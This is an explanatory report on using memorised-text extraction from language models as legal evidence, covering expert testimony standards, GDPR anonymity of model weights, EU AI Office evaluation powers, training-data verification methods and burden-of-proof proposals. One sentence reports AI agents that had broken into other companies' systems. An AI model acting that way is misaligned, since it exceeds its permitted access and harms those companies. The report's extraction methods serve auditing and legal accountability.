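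Mealey's reported in *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) that, according to the defendants, one proposed witness merely asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised certain works and repeated its answers. If that description is accurate, the testimony is worthless as evidence of memorisation, because ChatGPT cannot determine what another model's weights encode. In what appears to be the same dispute, authors reply that their expert is well qualified and used a language model for testing. Mealey's reports in *Authors* (2026) the expert's opinion that the model memorises the authors' "styles and works".

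Using a language model need not disqualify an expert's analysis, but ordinary software can find long exact matches and will give the same result every time. If the expert uses a language model to identify looser similarities, the court needs to know how often it is wrong. Similarity of style is a separate matter, because a model trained on other people's imitations of an author can reproduce the style without having memorised any of the author's sentences.

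American federal courts admit expert testimony only if the party offering it shows that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court held that judges may consider whether a method can be tested, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it. Testers who extract memorised text can meet all of these criteria if they plan ahead.

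An expert should report a false-positive rate measured with matched controls, as in the conformal test. The rate has to cover everything the expert tried, not only the passages shown to the court. Cooper writes that researchers consider a false claim of memorisation far worse than a missed one. A civil claimant in the United States needs only to show that inclusion is more likely than not, so courts can accept less certainty than researchers do, but to make that choice they need the expert to tell them how uncertain the result is.

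Defence experts who report that they extracted nothing should show that the same method works on a text the model is known to have memorised, such as *1984* for Llama 3.1 70B. Otherwise, a judge can't tell whether the model memorised little or the method failed to find what it had memorised.

The other side should be able to repeat an extraction test. This is fairly easy with an open-weight model, but Lemley and Cooper warn that outputs can vary even when the software always picks the most probable token. Different hardware or numerical precision can change which token is most probable, and some services send different prompts to different parts of a larger system. An expert should therefore record the exact model version, settings, software and date, and keep the raw outputs. A company can withdraw a production model before trial, so a claimant should ask early for an order to preserve the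 version tested. The developer could then rerun the same prompts on its stored copy.

The court should see every prompt, including any hidden instructions. Cooper examined the code behind *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* and found that the researchers had told GPT-4o to use every sentence of each plot summary in order, an instruction Cooper says the paper did not mention. That instruction makes short matches with the book much less surprising. Cooper could check because the code was public, but an opposing lawyer may have only the expert's report.

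Failed extraction attempts and the cost of extraction also matter, mainly for claims about what ordinary users see. An extraction that cost thousands of dollars can prove that a book was in the training data just as well as a cheap one, but few readers would spend that much instead of buying the book.

**Conflicts of interest.** Cooper reports that a growing share of research in this field comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits, and calls disclosure of funding and conflicts a bare minimum. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a good example of such disclosure, Lemley states that he has represented the defendants in some of the cases the article discusses, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and had no clients as of July 2026. A judge relying on the article's narrow view of when a model is a copy would want to know this, although having past clients does not make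 his argument wrong.

Courts may also have trouble finding an independent expert to assess extraction evidence. Cooper has co-written many of the main extraction studies and helped develop the standards by which experts judge the rest, so an expert who follows those standards is not a fully independent check on Cooper's work. In September 2026 Cooper announced a pause in starting new work on memorisation, partly because correcting other people's misconceptions about it was taking so much time.

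## Extraction tests in data-protection law

The GPT-2 study extracted one person's name, address and phone number. That result would be of little use in a copyright case, because copyright does not protect an address. But the person has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public.

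Training data that contains personal data clearly falls under the GDPR. The finished model does too only if its weights contain personal data. In that case, anyone who stores, shares or runs the model needs a legal ground, and people may be able to find out what the weights contain about them or have it removed.

Exact wording matters much less in data-protection law than in a copyright dispute over a novel. A model that gives someone's address in a sentence nobody has written before has disclosed personal data, even though it has not reproduced a training passage.

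### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether models trained on personal data fall outside the law once training is over. The Board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must judge each one separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data the developer used in training:

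- Somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model.
- Somebody obtains it by prompting the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

When authorities assess whether a model is anonymous, they have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

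The developer has to prove its claim. The EDPB expects it to document the web addresses the data came from, the steps taken to limit personal data, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. The tests might cover reproduction of training text, membership inference and several other attacks. If the documentation does not convince the authority that the developer took effective measures, the authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without extracting anything itself. By contrast, an author suing over a novel would normally have to prove that the novel was in the training data.

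Developers have a good reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR does not apply to running an unlawfully trained model if the developer can show that running it involves no personal data. If the model does contain personal data, a company that deploys it should check where the data came from and whether a court or authority has already found a violation.

### What a successful or failed test shows

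One successful extraction can defeat a claim that a model is anonymous, because the risk of extracting personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training data. If a few ordinary prompts produce one woman's home address, the claim can fail even if the model reveals nobody else's. The developer could still argue that the method was unrealistic, for instance because it took a million attempts and the tester already had to know the address.

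A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The EDPB states that passing tests against well-known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. Barmina and colleagues found that OLMo 3 reproduced more training text with no prompt than under attack.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without output filters. The EDPB therefore tells authorities to consider direct access to the model as well, which makes anonymity especially hard to prove for open-weight models.

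### Why a correct address may prove little

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the address of Anna Keller, who lives in a small German town, and it correctly answers "Lindenweg 12". This answer has at least four possible explanations.

The chatbot may have guessed. Lindenweg is a common German street name, and low house numbers are common too. If such guesses are right once in 800 attempts, a tester who asks about 10,000 people will get about a dozen correct addresses by luck.

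A model that gives Keller's address may have inferred it. One training document might name her as the town's pastor and another might give the address of the parsonage, though no document contains both her name and the address. The model may instead have retrieved the address from a sports club's website while answering. Or it may have memorised a passage in the training data that contained her name and address.

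A street and house number are only a few tokens long. Their length alone does not rule out a guess, so the tester needs to compare the result with controls.

The tester could switch retrieval off and ask the same question about 999 invented residents of the town. If the model often answers "Lindenweg 12" for them too, its answer for Keller is probably a guess. If it gives that address in 95 of 100 attempts for Keller and never for the others, it has almost certainly learned something that connects her to the address. Asking about Keller alone would not be enough, because a model can repeat the same wrong guess every time.

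Even this comparison cannot show whether the model memorised Anna Keller's address or inferred it. Someone would have to search the training data for a passage that gives her address, and the passage they found might be about another person with the same name.

The distinction between memorised and inferred data often matters less under the GDPR. The EDPB points out that people may be able to extract both accurate and inaccurate personal data from a model, because the model infers it statistically. An inferred address could therefore count against a claim that the model is anonymous, even if the model memorised no passage containing it. But the distinction matters a great deal if Keller wants to know which website the developer took her address from, because an inferred address may not have come from any single page.

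Short facts are also easier to search for than long passages. If the town has 20,000 addresses, someone with the weights could compute the probability of each one after the words "Anna Keller lives at". Cooper and colleagues computed probabilities for more passages than that from *The Great Gatsby* alone. Her real address might be clearly more probable than the others even if the model would generate it only once in a million attempts. A developer therefore cannot show that an address is safe just by showing that the model rarely produces it.

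### Do the weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data-protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that large language models do not store personal data. Its main argument is that a model does not store the name "Mia Müller", only tokens such as "Mü" and "ller" and the strength of the connections between them. The authority argues that a fragment such as "ller" does not point to a particular person, unlike the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data.

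The HmbBfDI also doubts that extraction changes this conclusion. Generated text can match the training data by coincidence, and checking for a real match requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. The authority adds that extraction attacks may take disproportionate effort or be illegal in Germany, in which case they would not count as reasonable means of identifying someone.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) rejects this view. It argues that the format of the data is irrelevant, since an MP3 or JPEG file can be personal data even though nobody can read it directly. Denmark's data-protection authority had compared models to statistical reports, which contain only aggregated results. Nolte and colleagues reply that a user can ask a model about a named person, which is impossible with a report.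 They add that inaccurate information can also be personal data.

Their last argument is based on an experiment in which they edited the weights of GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, so that it named "Macron" instead of "Trump" as president of the United States. They argue that if researchers can change a fact about a person by changing the weights, the weights must contain that fact.

The token argument seems weak because it would apply equally to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of codes for individual letters. The important question is whether the system can put the pieces back together for a particular person. The HmbBfDI also responds to a comparison with encryption by pointing out that no key can restore all of a model's training data. Although this is true, Keller needs only one line of that data to be recoverable.

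The authority's point about checking is stronger. Keller can recognise her own address without seeing the training data, but a stranger who gets ten plausible addresses from a model may not know which is real. An extraction that the attacker cannot verify reveals less, and an authority judging the risk should take that into account. The attacker may still be able to check an address in other ways, such as by looking at the name on the doorbell.

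Nolte and colleagues deliberately chose a famous person to avoid exposing a private one, so their experiment does not show how often weights contain facts about people whom the training data mentions only once or twice. They also read the EDPB's opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The opinion makes anonymity hard to prove, but it doesn't go that far.

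The two positions have very different practical consequences:

| | HmbBfDI | Nolte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR apply to personal data used in training? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the weights contain personal data? | No | Yes, if somebody can extract it by reasonably likely means |
| Can people request access to data in the weights, or its erasure? | No, but they can make requests about prompts and outputs | Yes, though a complete answer may be impossible |
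| Does storing or sharing the model need a legal ground? | No | Yes, if the weights contain personal data |

The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two. According to *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. On this view, the same weights might contain personal data for one user but not for another.

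Other German authorities pay more attention to extraction than Hamburg does. Baden-Württemberg's authority expects providers to assess whether outsiders can obtain personal data as output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal data-protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025 by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Two of its officials, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), write in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that training collections are so large and complex that, when in doubt, one should assume they still contain personal data after cleaning.

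### Informing people and answering their requests

A developer that scrapes personal data from the web must normally tell the people concerned what kinds of data it collected, why, and from what source. Article 14 of the GDPR makes an exception if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the developer must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The EDPB warns that large-scale scraping does not automatically qualify for the exception, even though few developers could contact everyone mentioned on billions of web pages.

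Under Article 15, a person can also ask whether a developer is using their data, receive a copy of it, and get any available information about its source. Keller could learn much more this way than from the AI Act's public training-data summary, which does not cover individuals. She does not need to extract anything first. If the developer still has the training data, it can search for her name and address and report which pages they came from. Both sides of the dispute over weights accept that the GDPR applies to the training data.

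Such a search could still miss a misspelled name or return hundreds of other Anna Kellers, so Keller may have to give the developer more personal details to help it find her data. If the developer has deleted the training data, only the model may be left to examine.

Nolte and colleagues suggest that developers could answer a request about the weights by running a set of prompts or letting the person propose some. Information that keeps appearing under different prompts and settings is more likely to be in the weights. The developer should explain that it cannot extract everything and that the model may invent answers. If the prompts produce nothing about Keller, the developer cannot truthfully tell her more than that.

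False output can also trigger rights. *Generative AI and data protection* describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave incorrect information about a person. OpenAI had neither corrected the information nor answered a request about what data it was using. A wrong answer is poor evidence of what was in the training data, because the model may have made it up. But even on the HmbBfDI's narrow view, the person can ask to access the output and have it corrected.

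Requests for erasure are harder to meet than requests for access. A developer can delete a web page from its training data, but that does not change a model it has already trained, and retraining without the page could cost millions. The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) explains that information in the weights is stored as statistical patterns, which are difficult to find, change or remove.

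The GPT-J experiment also shows why erasure is hard to verify. After the edit, the model output "Macron" for the original prompt, but it still output "Trump" when Nolte and colleagues asked about the president in a different way. A developer that had tested only the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that the old information was gone. Nolte and colleagues think some developers may be able to filter the output instead of changing the weights, which could work for a chatbot but not for an open-weight model.

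### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that one amendment would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data that could be used to identify somebody would not always have counted. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Commission wanted to remove pseudonymised data, which cannot be linked to a person without additional information, from the GDPR's scope, partly to make AI training easier.

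This could have made extraction much less important legally. Nolte and colleagues note that personal data in a model's weights can be seen as pseudonymised. A developer might then have argued that its model was outside the GDPR even though a tester had extracted somebody's address from it.

The EU's national governments rejected the new definition and kept the existing one in their joint position of 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They also want the EDPB to give guidance on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. An earlier Council working paper proposed adding the standard of "means reasonably likely to be used" to the body of the GDPR, because it now appears only in the recitals. That would give the EDPB's test for models a firmer legal basis.

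The governments also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. According to Rudl, their text would allow this where a company has a "legitimate interest", and people would keep the right to object. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" and argues that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. In December 2025, Germany's data-protection authorities had agreed in the DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* that AI models need specific rules.

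A clearer legal ground for training would not by itself remove the right to ask what data a developer holds. But the digital-rights network EDRi warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that an earlier draft also affected transparency duties and people's ability to use their rights. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can begin only after that. Until the changes become law, the current definition of personal data still applies.

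## How regulators could use extraction results

A publisher that has extracted a page of its novel from a chatbot could take the page to a regulator instead of suing. The regulator can demand records that the publisher will not see. The AI Office is the regulator for the EU's rules on training data.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to request information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

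The Commission normally starts by requesting information. According to RGPD's *Article 91*, it may ask for the technical documentation a provider must keep, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. It could ask, for example, which companies supplied a provider's book data.

If the answers are not sufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access a provider may have to give, which can include the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do.

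Both provisions would help with extraction. Evaluators who have the weights can compute exact generation probabilities without interference from refusals or output filters. If the provider keeps no log of the tests, it cannot find out which passages the evaluators tried and block them.

The regulation lists kinds of access to the model, its code and the computers that run it. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention the training data. Officials who want to know whether a passage is in the training data would probably have to ask the provider to search for it and report the result.

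At the end of the process, the Commission can require corrections or impose a fine. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but he was answering a question about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. A misleading training-data summary is much more likely to lead to an order to correct it than to a recall.

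Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a mistake that reasonable care would not have prevented should not lead to a fine.

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Extraction could therefore be far more useful for checking a provider's answers to the Commission than for checking the published summaries, most of which are too vague to contradict. An official can ask a precise question, such as whether the provider collected any text after March 2025. If the provider says no and its model reproduces an article from June 2025, the false answer may be an offence in itself.

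Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, so they could rerun any extraction test in it and look for mistakes. They may also see any unpublished manuscripts that a publisher offers as matched controls. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the other side may get access to them, although confidentiality rules apply.

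In July 2026 the EU also gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the new supervision regime covers AI systems built on a model from the same company, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The duty to publish a training-data summary applies to models, not systems, so it is unclear whether inspectors could use this power to examine a training corpus.

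### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that these developers had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not replying.

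Officials did not need to test a model for either of these reasons. Anybody can see that a summary is missing, but checking whether a published one is accurate takes much more work, and the AI Office has few people to do it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the first requests also covered cybersecurity and the safety of the most advanced models. A complaint that includes a documented test with controls would save the staff much of the work that a screenshot of a chatbot would leave them to do.

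A publisher could submit such a test through the online complaint tool that the AI Office now has. If a complaint comes from a downstream provider (a company that builds products on somebody else's model), the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the resulting case. The implementing regulation does not give other complainants, such as publishers, the same right.

Mätzler also mentions a tool for whistleblowers. An employee who saw the company download a pirate library can tell the AI Office where and when the company got the books, which extracted passages can't show.

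### The limit on checking individual works

Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the AI Office should monitor whether providers have published a summary of their training data and adopted a copyright policy, without "a work-by-work assessment of the training data in terms of copyright compliance". Officials will therefore not decide whether a developer had permission to use a particular novel.

The recital rules out judging whether the use of a work was lawful. The notice that the European Commission published with its template goes further, stating that the AI Office will not carry out "checks whether specific content has been used or not" for training. A publisher that asks the AI Office to confirm that its novel was in the training data should expect a refusal.

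Extraction results might still be admissible for checking whether a provider's disclosure is accurate. The same notice requires providers to fill in the template accurately and in good faith, and lets the AI Office verify that they have done so. Suppose a provider states that its training data contained no fiction, but its model reproduces long passages from 40 novels. The statement is false, and the AI Office can establish that without deciding who owns the rights to any of the novels.

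Each of the 40 passages shows that specific content was used, which the Commission said it would not check. A provider facing a fine could argue that it had relied on that statement. Also, if one extracted passage is enough to call a summary inaccurate, thousands of authors could each send in a passage, and the AI Office would end up assessing works one by one after all.

This objection is convincing when a complaint concerns a single novel, because the only dispute is then whether the provider used it. It is much less convincing when a provider has made a general statement about a type of content or a collection date, and the passages are samples used to test that statement. Recitals help courts interpret EU legislation but cannot override its articles, and Article 92 allows evaluations of a provider's compliance with any of its obligations under the Act. The notice only describes how the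 Commission will supervise providers, and the Commission can revise it. If the Commission did fine a provider on this basis, the EU's Court of Justice could cancel the fine.

Disputes about single works belong elsewhere, and the Commission's notice suggests mediation or Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. That article lets a court hearing an infringement case order disclosure of the origin of infringing goods or services, if the claimant's request is justified and proportionate. A long extracted passage would help justify the request.

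### Four possible uses

Extraction results are most useful for opening an inquiry, when the evidence does not have to prove much. If a long, original extract passes a test against matched controls, officials can ask the provider which entry in its summary covers text of that kind. If the suspicion is wrong, the provider loses some time answering a letter. The provider is also in the best position to give any innocent explanation, such as a licence from a company that republishes news articles.

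One good passage can be enough to contradict a precise denial, such as a stated latest collection date. The tester has to check that the provider's summary covers the version of the model under test, because providers sometimes train a model further after releasing it. The Commission asks them to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially, so a provider could have added a small amount of newer text without yet having to report it.

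Regulators can use extraction to spot-check the data a provider has declared. Memorised passages that occur only in a declared dataset are weak confirmation that the provider used it, and they do not show how much of it was used. Declared data is more useful for measuring how sensitive a test is. If a test flags only 5% of the passages a provider admits using, its failure to flag other passages of the same kind is weak evidence that the provider did not use them.

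Before publishing its training-data summary, a developer could run the extraction test on sources that the draft does not mention and investigate any hits. This is easy for a company that has the weights, and could prevent an embarrassing mistake. However, a developer that still has its training data would learn more by searching it. Extraction is most useful when the developer's records are incomplete, for example because it started from another company's open-weight model or bought data from a broker who did not disclose its source. Passing its own test would not show outsiders that the developer's summary is complete.

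### A worked example

Suppose the AI Office asks a provider whether it trained its model on commercially published novels, and the provider says no. The Office appoints independent experts to check. A publishers' association gives the experts a catalogue of 50,000 novels, all published before the model's training data cutoff.

The experts draw 1,000 novels at random and take one passage from each, so that a single heavily memorised book can't dominate the result. They replace any passage they find quoted in reviews or on fan sites.

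They collect 9,999 matched control passages from novels of the same kinds published after the training data ended. They set the target false-positive rate at 0.1%. Under the conformal test, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score, since 0.1% of 10,000 is 10. With only 999 controls, the threshold would have depended on a single passage.

Before they see any scores, the experts write all of this down, including the model version, the prompts and the rule for replacing passages. They do not tell the provider which novels they drew. Then they compute the generation probability of each passage, which takes about 11,000 passes through the model.

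If none of the novels had been in the training data, the expected number of false claims would be at most:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

The test flags 60 passages.

Chance cannot plausibly explain this result. Since the expected number of false claims is at most 1, the probability of 60 or more false claims is at most 1 in 60, even if the passages' scores depend on one another. If the scores are independent, the probability is less than one in a trillion. The controls may not match the novels perfectly, but for even half of the 60 claims to be false, the true false-positive rate would have to be about 3%, thirty times the target.

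Far fewer hits would have meant nothing. If the expected number of false claims is 1, the test will flag two or more passages by chance about a quarter of the time, so an association that accused the provider after finding two could easily be wrong.

The 60 hits therefore show that text from dozens of these novels was in the training data. Because the experts drew the novels at random, they can also estimate memorisation across the whole catalogue. After allowing for sampling error and false claims, they can conclude that the model has memorised the tested kind of passage from at least about 4.5% of the 50,000 novels, or some 2,250.

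The true number of novels in the training data could be far higher than this minimum. If the test catches one in ten of the passages that were in the data, about 590 of the 1,000 novels were included, and if it catches only 6%, nearly all were. The experts cannot determine from the 940 unflagged passages which estimate is closer to the truth.

About one of the 60 claims could be false, and the experts do not know which. This hardly matters to the AI Office, which is checking a general statement about novels, but it matters more to an author who wants to sue over one of the 60 passages.

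The hits also don't show whether the provider downloaded a pirate library or used a large web archive without realising that it contained pirated chapters. Its answer to the AI Office was wrong in both cases, but only the first would clearly justify a fine for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect information. The next step would be to give the provider the 60 passages and ask it to find them in its training data.

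### Checking the records directly

Searching a training corpus for an exact phrase is not technically difficult. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that can count the occurrences of a phrase in about 20 milliseconds. The index needs about 7 bytes per token, so one for 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 105 terabytes of storage, a small expense for a company that can afford to train on so much text. Once the index exists, looking up all 60 passages would take a few seconds.

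Unlike extraction, a search can also find a novel that the model did not memorise, count the copies and show which files they came from. But it may miss altered copies, and it can only find text in the collection that the provider makes available. If the provider removed the novel from that collection after training on it, the search will not find it.

An official could use a few dozen passages extracted from a model to test whether a provider's records are complete, before relying on those records for the thousands of works that the model does not reproduce.

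Officials or claimants may prefer to search the data themselves. In the American news publishers' lawsuit, the publishers searched under supervision on machines that OpenAI controlled. This arrangement keeps the data from leaking, but it is slow and makes the inspectors depend on the company they are investigating. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested.

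A provider could also alter its records before anyone inspects them. A cryptographic commitment makes this detectable. The provider runs its training files through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters, and deposits the string with a regulator. Later changing even one comma in the files would produce a different string. The string reveals nothing useful about the data.

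Providers can arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash combines two hashes from the level below. This lets them prove that a document is in the collection without showing the others. For 10 billion documents, the proof needs about 34 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte. Proving that a text is absent is much harder, because a copy with one changed comma has a different hash.

Commitments take very little computation. A single processor core hashing one gigabyte a second could process 60 terabytes, enough for about 15 trillion tokens, in less than a day. The EU template does not require one. But a commitment proves only that the files have not changed since the deposit, not that the provider trained its model on those files or that it used no other data.

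*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to close that gap. The developer commits to its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each and checks that the resulting weights are almost the same as the developer's. The developer must also fix in advance the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so that it cannot reorder the data later to make a false record fit.

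The second part of the method relies on memorisation. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the model supposedly just saw, the record is probably false. This works better than ordinary membership inference because the verifier can compare the checkpoints from before and after.

The method was designed to catch large deceptions. If a developer secretly added one novel, it might affect only a single stretch of training, and a verifier who repeated 1% of the stretches would have a 1% chance of picking that one. The verifier also needs access to all the data and a lot of computing power. Exact repetition is also difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to get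 identical results on different types of chip, but the largest language model it tested was a small version of GPT-2.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that it trained a model on the data it committed to, without revealing the data or the weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, produced such proofs for an image model with 10 million parameters. Anyone can verify one in a fraction of a second, but generating one took about 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and Llama 3.1 70B has 7,000 times as many parameters as the image model.

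| Method | Cost | Who sees the training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction with controls | Low with the weights, higher without | Nobody | Misses most of the data |
| Search by the provider | Low once an index exists | The provider | The provider may search the wrong files |
| Supervised inspection | Many hours of expert time | Inspectors | Depends on the provider's cooperation |
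| Cryptographic commitment | Very low | Nobody | Does not link the files to the model |
| Repeating parts of the training | High | The verifier | Can miss small additions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Far too high for large models | Nobody | Not yet practical |

The low-cost methods in the table would work well together. A provider could deposit a commitment when it releases a model and search the committed files when the AI Office asks. Evaluators could then use extraction to look for text that the files ought to contain. A provider determined to commit fraud could still keep a second, secret collection, but it would have to make sure the model never reproduced any of it.

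### Shifting the burden of proof

With all of these checks, the rights holder or regulator has to prove that the provider used a work. Some lawmakers would rather put the burden of proof on the provider.

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament urged new rules to protect creative works from AI training, as reported in Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71 and is not binding. The legal affairs committee's proposed text, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. Under certain conditions, a provider that was not fully transparent would face a rebuttable presumption that it had used any relevant protected work. The provider could overcome this presumption by proving that it had not used the work.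 If it lost in court, it would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs.

Under this proposal, the presumption would depend on what the provider had failed to disclose, so a novelist would not need to extract any text. It could therefore help novelists like Joseph Finder, even though Llama memorised almost none of his thriller.

The committee also suggested that providers should leave watermarks in protected works unaltered and offer tools to search training materials for them. That would solve one of the main problems with planted markers, that developers can remove them. The EU's Intellectual Property Office could act as an intermediary and tell rights holders when a provider had used their works.

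As introduced in December 2025, a bill by French senators would presume that an AI system has used a protected work if there is an indication that makes the use plausible. The indication could relate to how a company developed or deployed the system, or to what the system produced. The company could rebut the presumption. A bill that starts in the Senate also needs the National Assembly's agreement to become law.

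An extracted passage would be a strong indication of use under the French text, but much weaker output, such as a plot summary or a five-word match, might also count. Unless courts asked for a comparison with unseen texts, they would presume use in many cases where there was none.

The best argument for a presumption is that the provider has the evidence. A provider might be able to search its own training data in a few seconds, while a publisher may spend thousands of dollars on tests and still find nothing. With a presumption, the lack of evidence about training that Szpunar noted in his 2026 opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* would have counted against Google rather than the publisher. A presumption would also give companies a good reason to keep proper records, because they could not rebut it by pointing to failed extractions.

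Opponents can reply that it is very hard to prove a work was absent from training data containing trillions of tokens. A provider might search for a novel, find nothing and still be unable to rule out a badly scanned copy. If it had deleted the data, perhaps to comply with privacy law, it could not search at all. Small developers would find this hardest, and some authors would win cases about books that the provider had not used.

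Another problem with the Parliament's version is that the presumption of use will apply to practically every provider, however honest, if anything less than complete transparency triggers it. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, so almost every blog post and forum comment of any length may be a protected work, and no company that trains on the web could itemise them all. The phrase "under certain conditions" leaves room for a narrower rule. For example, the law could presume use only if a provider refused to search for a passage that the rights holder had named, or had not kept the data needed to search.

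Even an unrebutted presumption that a developer used a work would not always settle a case. The EU's exception for text and data mining may allow the use if the work's owner has not opted out, so the developer could admit using the work and argue that it was entitled to.

The Commission has not taken up the idea. Its written reply to the Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), does not mention the presumption. In the reply, the Commission promises to explore other ways for rights holders to get the information they need and to look into measures that would strengthen their position in enforcement. A consultation that covered the use of protected content in AI closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

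### The incentive to hide memorised text

If extracted text can start an inquiry or trigger a presumption, developers have a reason to stop their models from producing it. Filtering the output is the easiest way, and it removes the evidence without the developer disclosing anything more.

EU policy already encourages output filters. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reducing the risk of infringing output. Filters protect authors from chatbots that give away their books, but they also make it harder for a novelist to find out whether a model was trained on a book.

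The French bill would add to this incentive, because a system's output is one of the triggers for its presumption. Developers could avoid that trigger by suppressing output, though other evidence, such as a website's crawler logs, could still support the presumption. The Parliament's trigger does not have this weakness, because filtering output does not make an incomplete summary complete.

Regulators can also test models without the filters that block memorised text. The implementing regulation already requires providers to remove technical constraints that would seriously interfere with an evaluation, and it allows the Commission to ask for the weights. If a developer has trained the model itself to forget certain passages, removing the filter will not bring them back. Regulators would then need an earlier checkpoint, if the developer has kept one, or the training data.
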